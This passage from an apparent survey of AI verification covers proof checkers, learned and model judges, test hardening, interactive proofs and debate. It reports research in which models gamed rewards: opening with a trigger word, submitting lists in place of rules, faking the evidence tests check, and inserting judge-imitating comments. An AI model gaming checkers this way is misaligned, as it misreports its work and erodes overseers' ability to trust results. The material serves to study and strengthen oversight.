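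Proofs of this kind can also expose empty statements. Requiring the proposer to show that a statement's assumptions can be met would have blocked the theorem about 3ˣ = 5, and requiring a proof that N exists would have blocked the translation of the textbook's remark.

Of these remedies, the two that work best against a proposer that writes its own definitions are having a human write the statement in trusted definitions and requiring a proof of its key properties. Tests and model reviews mainly catch honest mistakes. But required properties help only if people think of them and can express them in terms they already trust. This is possible for prime numbers and file formats, but much harder for a concept like harm, which some proposals for overseeing advanced AI would have to specify.

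Where many tasks have the same form, people can write one generator that produces all the specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes this approach for translating material from Rocq into Lean, and reports that it was 350 times faster than manual verification. The amount of human oversight stays the same however many items the AI translates. The proposer cannot influence the individual specifications, but a mistake in the generator can affect all of them.

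## Checkers that test or judge instead of proving

People can write a formal specification for a file format, but not for most of the work they give to AI systems, such as fixing a bug sensibly or planning a good trip. Developers check such work by running tests, by training a second model to predict a score, or by having a language model judge the answer. Each of these checkers accepts some wrong answers, so how far an acceptance can be trusted depends on the proposer as well as the checker. Separating the two was supposed to avoid that dependence.

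### The arithmetic of false acceptance

Suppose a checker passes one wrong candidate in 1,000. A proposer that submits n independent wrong candidates gets at least one accepted with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 100 candidates and 63% for 1,000. With a sound checker the probability is zero for every n.

The value of an acceptance also depends on how often the proposer is right. If a share q of its proposals are right, and the checker passes all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

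(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f).

With f = 0.001 and q = 1%, this comes to 9%. With the same checker, it is 0.1% if the proposer is right half the time and 50% if the proposer is right once in 1,000 attempts. How far an accepted answer can be trusted therefore depends on the proposer as well as the checker.

More attempts do not reduce this share, because every acceptance carries the same risk. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed a small set of tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

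Extra attempts can even do harm. A model solves the easy problems in its first few tries, so later tries go mostly to problems it cannot solve, where any answer that passes is wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each false acceptance, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

### Errors that a proposer can find

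All these figures assume that the checker errs at random, but real errors have causes. A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain phrase may have an error rate of one in 1,000 only because few answers contain the phrase. A proposer that finds the phrase can get every wrong answer accepted on the first try by including it. The measured rate applies only to answers like those tested, and a proposer that searches for errors submits different ones.

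In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models to add and subtract decimals. They could check every answer exactly, so they added faults to the checker on purpose. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because one model learned to answer in Chinese.

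False acceptances triggered by a particular word did lasting damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then stopped improving, because every answer earned the full reward whether or not it was good. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by made-up output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

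The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another run, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and the model stopped improving early. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept only answers that erred in one direction. This checker made fewer errors, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to err in that direction.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests whether researchers can predict which errors a model will exploit. One model trained against a deliberately exploitable judge never learned to exploit it. The model produced the relevant kind of answer in only 5 of 76,800 samples.

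The direction of the errors varies with the type of checker. Gupta and Joshi report these examples:

| Checker | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with the known one | Rejecting right answers | Rejected 10.4% of right answers to a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones |
| Tests of a program | Accepting wrong programs | On 28.5% of sampled repair tasks, an attacker found a wrong repair that passed |
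| Language-model judge | Accepting wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to the same maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones |

The figure for tests comes from a deliberate search, and the other two come from ordinary answers. Judges do much worse under attack. Short meaningless strings raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for one judge, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

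### Lists submitted in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like guessing a loop invariant. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given labels.

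Some models submitted a list instead, stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others put the list in the form of a rule, under which a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars identified by name. Both passed because the checker tested only the trains in the puzzle. But the models had been told to give the underlying pattern, so these were false acceptances.

With the x-plus-7 program, the same trick would be to list the values of x seen in test runs. A proof checker would reject that list because the next pass through the loop would produce a value that isn't on it. The train puzzles have no next pass, so Helff and colleagues needed another way to check beyond the examples.

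The check renames all the trains and cars, leaves colours and other properties unchanged, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The two puzzles are logically equivalent, so a rule about red cars still gives the right labels. An answer that just lists names fails because those names are no longer in the puzzle. The check doesn't require knowing the right rule or having access to the model's internals. The table gives results for some of the models on 1,000 puzzles.

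| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only the usual checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 80% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0% |

Over 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend extra computation on finding shortcuts. But for GPT-5 mini, more effort produced many more real rules than lists.

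Models trained without reinforcement learning on checkable rewards never submitted lists, but some models trained with it didn't either. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open Olmo models are better evidence. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which received more of the same training, took 13.

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual checker and the other with the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

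The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, but only the checker differed between the runs, so it very probably caused the difference. The repaired checker could still accept a rule that merely lists the examples. A model could describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths, and join the descriptions with "or". This list would still pass after renaming, and detecting it would require new trains or a limit on the rule's length.

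### Frozen, refitted and exact checkers

Learned checkers often score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, and a proposer can raise its score step by step. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured how well three checkers withstood this kind of search. Each task had a hidden program made of four arithmetic operations. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

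The exact checker ran the candidate program. A learned checker, trained on 1,000 random programs, predicted the true reward using only which operations the candidate contained and which were next to each other. The search tried 16 small changes at each step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued for 250 steps. In the third condition, after every 25 steps, the researchers ran 25 of the programs the search had visited and refitted the learned checker to the results.

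The search reached a true reward of 0.869 with the exact checker. With the frozen learned checker, it got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the checker overrated, and ended at 0.178. Refitting the checker raised the final reward to 0.297. The refitted checker stopped overrating the programs that the search had found, but it still scored programs using only neighbouring operations, and such a checker cannot identify most good programs however often it is refitted.

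The exact checker is sound only because the experiment defines success as matching eight outputs. If the goal were to recover the hidden program, the checker would have the same weakness as the usual checker for the train puzzles.

The advantage of refitting was less clear in a larger experiment, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs. The same kind of search reached 0.207 against the refitted checker and 0.211 against the frozen one. Reddy and Karmakar traced this to a flaw in the search, which stopped moving because it compared new candidates with a score from before the refit. After they fixed the flaw, the search reached 0.282 against the refitted checker and 0.211 against the frozen one. Refitting also worked against an adversary that switched to untested kinds of program after every refit.

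A checker's errors can be exploited even if nobody searches for them. Suppose a proposer draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If true quality G and score P follow bell curves with correlation ρ, both measured in standard deviations from the average, then

G = ρP + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to P. Choosing the highest P does nothing to the noise, so the chosen candidate is on average ρ times as far above the mean as the one an exact checker would pick. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 gives half the benefit for any N. But in the larger experiment, a learned checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the exact checker's result when choosing from 4,096 programs. Its errors were not pure noise. It consistently overrated certain features, and the top score among thousands of honest candidates tends to go to one with those features.

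Reddy and Karmakar also trained a small language model to write Python programs, once with each of four rewards:

| Source of the reward | Average reward by that source | Average reward by running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen learned checker | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned checker, refitted to a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned checker, refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
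| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The model trained against the frozen checker received the highest score from its checker but wrote the worst programs. Its programs had been much better partway through training, peaking at 0.617. Refitting the checker required test results for only a tenth of the programs. Refitting it on a language model's verdicts instead still helped, but less, because the verdicts were often wrong. Each reward was tested in only one run, and all four runs ended below their peaks, so some of the decline may have another cause.

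The researchers had hoped that the size of the corrections at each refit would warn them when the model was exploiting the checker, but its correlation with the actual gap was only 0.06. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more generally, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, that what developers observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors that the checker accepts, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. Developers need separate information about correctness, such as an audit of some of the answers.

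Such checks may have to be frequent. In the decimal experiments, a correct checker at every tenth step rescued the run that had stopped improving, but the run that had collapsed needed one at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Generous checkers and model judges

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a checker's errors in a model's favour do more damage than errors against it, and estimated how much more. Besides the checker that taught a model to pad its explanations, they tested one that rewarded naming the relevant features but did not penalise naming others. It reported a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692, again because of padding. Another checker, which was missing one of the task's rules, misjudged 10% of all requests but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations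 correctly and tended to score them too low.

They summarised the damage, meaning the loss in true score compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is how often the checker prefers the worse of two explanations and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed at all. For checkers that scored too high, β was 1.81, and for those that scored too low it was 0.77. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, this predicts a loss of 0.22 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Neither constant held up when the researchers repeated the work with different software, but generous checkers again did more damage.

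Random errors sometimes did harm in this task. When the checker had a 15% chance of misreading each of the ten features, it misread at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.678.

One of their checkers used a language model to identify the features that an explanation named. Its rankings were mostly right, and training against it worked about as well as exact training. Its task was narrow, and language-model judges with broader tasks have done worse. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested two checkers on 450 human-graded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Only 53% of the attempts that a language-model judge accepted were successful. The other checker used fixed rules to compare exact details, such as which email the agent had answered, and used a model only for free text. Of the attempts it accepted, 99%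 were successful, and it accepted 95% of all successful attempts.

Even this combination failed in an earlier version. During training, an agent learned to fill its replies with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of replies, and the problem did not return in their later experiments.

A better judge may only delay such problems. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within one family of models, weaker judges are exploited sooner during training. This is a concern when a system is more capable than the judge overseeing it. Debate is one proposal for helping a weak judge.

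### Hardening tests against stronger models

Tests of software are easier to repair than a judge's opinion, because each exploit shows something a test failed to check. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first looked for such exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Three leading models were told to pass the tests without doing the work, and they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, without being able to read the tests' code. Some exploits faked the evidence that a test checked for, and others technically met a requirement with something that had no effect.

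The figure measures how many tasks these models could exploit when told to try, not how often models cheat unprompted. A stronger attacker would probably exploit more tasks. A language model classified which successes were cheating. People reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes.

The researchers then used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair tests automatically. They began by moving the tests to a separate computer environment that receives only the agent's finished output, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. Then a repeating cycle began:

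1. One copy of the model reads the tests and looks for a way to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, another copy proposes a repair.
3. A reviewer rejects the repair if it changes what the task requires.
4. Known honest solutions have to pass the repaired tests.
5. A fresh copy of the model has to solve the task honestly.

A repair takes effect only if it passes the last three steps, and the next attack targets the repaired version. The table shows the share of passing attempts by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. The final row is a comparison in which repairs took effect without those steps.

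| Tests | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks after reading the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired without validation | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Hardening the tests with a weaker model therefore helped a great deal against a stronger model that could not read them, but an attacker that could read them still succeeded most of the time. A sound proof checker does not depend on secrecy, so its developers can publish all of its code without weakening it. Secrecy may also be hard to maintain during training, because a model learns about the tests from its rewards even if it never reads them.

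The remaining weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of tasks that were easy to exploit. If every attack without help had an independent 12.1% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once on 32% of the tasks, but they did so on only 17.6%.

Giving the weaker model access to the tests was important. When it lacked that access, attackers that could read the tests succeeded 91.2% of the time after the repairs. Repeated rounds also mattered, because a repair often made a different exploit possible. When the model instead collected up to 15 exploits and made one validated repair, these attackers succeeded 83.3% of the time.

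The full procedure lowered the honest pass rate on Terminal Bench by about two percentage points, compared with 22 points when no one validated the repairs. The drop was larger on a set of automatically generated tasks, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old tests accepted, since the researchers counted every pass in an honest attempt as a success. On the other hand, the figures leave out any task broken by the move to a separate environment, because the researchers kept only the 155 of 241 tasks whose reference solution passed there and that Luna could solve there.

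Stricter tests can also reject good work in other ways. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The new tests rejected about one in five repairs that had previously passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the first version of the new tests demanded details of one particular solution for 53 of the 500 tasks, and the developers had to revise or remove those tests before the main evaluation.

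Human reviewers also miss this fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of 102 tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Before the revision, the tests for 75 of these tasks required wording, ordering or other behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

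## Interactive proofs and debate as ways to strengthen a weak checker

Interactive proofs and debate leave the checker weak and change how it deals with the proposer, whereas the repairs in the previous section all improved the checker. In an interactive proof, the checker asks random questions that a lying proposer cannot reliably answer. In a debate, a second AI system looks for mistakes in the first one's answer. Both methods are meant to let a limited checker, such as a person, judge work that it could not check alone.

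### When checking is easier than producing

Checking is easiest when a right answer comes with a short certificate, as a true claim about a loop may come with an invariant. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Is 8,051 the product of two smaller whole numbers?" is one such question, and its certificate is 83 × 97. Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP, no computer can find the certificate quickly. They write this belief as P ≠ NP.

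If a plan has a harmful effect, a description of that effect can serve as a certificate that the plan is harmful. But "this plan has no harmful effect" is a claim about every possible consequence, and nobody knows a short certificate for such claims in general. An invariant can cover infinitely many passes of a loop only because the program follows exact rules and somebody has defined which states are bad, whereas a plan carried out in the world comes with no exact rules and no definition of which outcomes are bad.

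People disagree about how much this matters for overseeing AI. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* defends OpenAI's plan for AI systems to do alignment research (work on making AI behave as people intend) and for people to evaluate the results. The plan depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike calls a very general principle. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that checking is easy enough for people to delegate work so freely.

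Leike starts with formal problems. If P ≠ NP, there is a large class of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier for other problems. Writing a program that halts is easy, for example, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A defender of the principle that checking is easier than finding can reply that the checker may demand a proof with each program and reject any program without one. Proof tools work this way, but this only helps if someone can state and prove the property that matters.

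Leike then gives examples from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the work takes. The sceptics suspect a selection effect, because people hold contests in things they can judge and buy things they can assess. Wentworth looks at the ordinary goods in his house and expects many of them to have flaws that he never noticed. Leike mentions food supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because buyers cannot test them. One reply is that noticing a refrigerator's flaws is still easier than building a better refrigerator. That is true, but it only supports the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing, and checking may still be too hard to do reliably.

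His last example is academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. But the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees deciding at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. Reviewers also don't have to catch every error, and few authors set out to deceive them.

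Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. He adds that if code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman.

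The two sides disagree least about flaws that someone else has found. A defender has to search everywhere for a security hole that an attacker can hide in one place, but confirming the hole is usually easy once someone points to it. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws, and a person could confirm them. Sceptics object that confirming one flaw after another never shows that none are left. Debate is meant to answer this objection by giving the second system a strong incentive to find any remaining flaw.

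### Random questions

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier that can flip coins. An honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

A standard example concerns graphs, which consist of points and edges between them. Two graphs are the same if renaming the points of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six edges, and every point has two neighbours, but no renaming turns one into the other. A suitable renaming is a short certificate that two graphs are the same. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of different graphs, and with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings to rule out. A prover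 can still convince a verifier that two graphs differ:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. If the prover is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no information about the coin, so the prover has a 1/2 chance of being right. A false claim survives k rounds with probability

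(1/2)ᵏ,

which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty.

This bound holds however clever the prover is, because the randomness comes from the verifier. Each round is a new, independent test, unlike a second query to a judge with a fixed weakness. A prover that repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times multiplies its chance of succeeding at least once by at most 1,000, and adding ten rounds to each attempt offsets that increase. The verifier must keep each coin flip secret, because a prover that saw the result could always answer correctly.

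Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that conversations of this general kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially many steps. PSPACE includes all of NP and perfect play in any game of limited length.

A model can learn to act as the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. A model could answer that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier is sound on every question, whatever the model has learned. Training affects only how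 many right answers the model can prove, and the guarantee for this is an average over the questions it is likely to meet. Because the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, reinforcement learning against it almost never rewards one.

In 2024, Kirchner and co-authors at OpenAI tried a looser version, called a prover-verifier game, on school mathematics problems. A small model learned to recognise correct solutions. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small one accepted and, in a second role, wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people given little time became better at judging solutions from the first role and worse at judging those from the second. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that such games train models to reason readably rather than to reach true conclusions. The verifier in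 these games is also a learned model, so no theorem limits how often it accepts wrong solutions.

Shamir's theorem applies only to computations with an exact definition. Checking a legal contract involves questions such as "would a lawyer find this clause clear?", which a computer can only treat as a black box that returns answers. Interactive proofs with one prover do not work in general for such computations. If the result changes whenever a single answer changes, the verifier has to check every answer itself.

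Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the answers change. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however many the full computation involves. The version that needs so few judgements is secure against provers with realistic, but not unlimited, computing power. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes.

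### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover instead. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

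One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one number is left:

| Range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, 3 above | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, 2 above | 13 to 16 |
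| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, 1 above | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds. If Alice's original count had been right, she could have split it truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false claim to expose.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, whose work grows only moderately with the size of the question. Single-prover interactive proofs reach the same class, but debate still works when the judge is a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation by a circuit of s logic gates, a judge can decide after reading at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 33 bits for a billion gates.

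The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues also rely on the broader claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. In the prime game, Bob knows which half to dispute only if he can count the primes himself.

The obfuscated-argument problem arises when Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a false step but cannot find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with an example from Beth Barnes. Let x be the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor of x. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so both know that one of her statements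 is false. But finding out which one means factoring x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. Bob has to guess a range, and he will probably guess wrong and lose, even though Alice did almost no work to make the false claim. Earlier experiments with debate had produced arguments like this without anyone planning them.

### Two protocols for debaters with limited computing power

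*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice must write out every step of her work. Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that for a computation of T steps, some of which are human judgements, an honest debater needs about T · log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, regardless of T. The protocol also allows questions to separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, as when police interview suspects in different rooms.

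A second theorem covers human judges who disagree. Suppose Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one as flawed. She must state how likely a person is to agree, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. Small errors could add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes that the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ, for some constant K, if no answer's probability shifts by more than δ. The honest side then wins at least 3/5 of the time, and a majority vote over 101 debates raises this to about 98%.

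The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T. Even at K = 1, the constants printed in the protocol require millions of judgements of a single disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants, and tell readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice must explain every step. To claim that x has no factors, she would have to write out tests of more numbers than anyone could list. But this requirement also rules out true claims that have no complete argument of manageable length in steps that people can judge.

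Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, makes it possible again to check an argument by examining only part of it. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last one. In the factoring example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one statement is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice does not know which one is false either. If she picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero.

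The guarantee depends on how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the claim is that most do. Overturning a sixth of all studies would remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

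For a debate with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds:

- If Alice tells the truth, can answer every question that comes up and has a ρ-stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice's strategy, some Bob can limit her average reward to (the share of her answers that are right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with 1/η². If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and such arguments exist for nearly all the questions, almost all of Alice's answers will be right.

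The second bound does not require stability, so a dishonest Alice cannot profit by hiding a flaw that neither debater can find. But an honest Alice with a correct but unstable argument loses too, so in the terms used for proof checkers, the protocol gives up some completeness to keep soundness. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because every step has to hold. The computing power Bob needs also grows quickly. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096, and making η smaller than that multiplies the computing power Bob needs by more than 16 million, on top of other factors.

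An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Debate in practice

Most experiments use simpler forms of debate than the theorems do. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. The table shows how the judge's score changed when the critic took part, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

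| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after reading a critique. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's ability from that of the judge's checking. Letting the debaters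 respond to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The same model played Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers had the right answers but did not use them to compute this reward.

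Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that imitated the judge or a critic. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from the right answers. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

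In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people as judges. Each of 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of right choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. Guessing would give 50%. On related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues report this as a carry-over of the benefit, but the change had a p-value of 1.0 in their own test, so it is no evidence of a carry-over.

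When models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

### Judges with blind spots

The theorems assume that the judge decides the last step correctly, or at least with known probabilities. A consistent error breaks that assumption. Suppose the judge in the prime game believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about every other number from 1 to 128, an error rate below 1%. The range contains 31 primes, but Alice claims 32 and always places the extra one in the half that contains 91. Her counts for the halves without 91 are true, so Bob loses if he challenges one of them. If he follows the false count down to 91, the judge sides with Alice. She therefore wins every time, however often the debate is repeated.

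A robust question would avoid this, such as "Are more than a fifth of these numbers prime?", which has the same answer whether or not 91 counts as prime. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open which computations debate can verify when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

Human judges make errors that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to frame the rest. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the figure does not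 measure the effect of rhetoric in general, but training a debater to win would also select for tactics that change verdicts.

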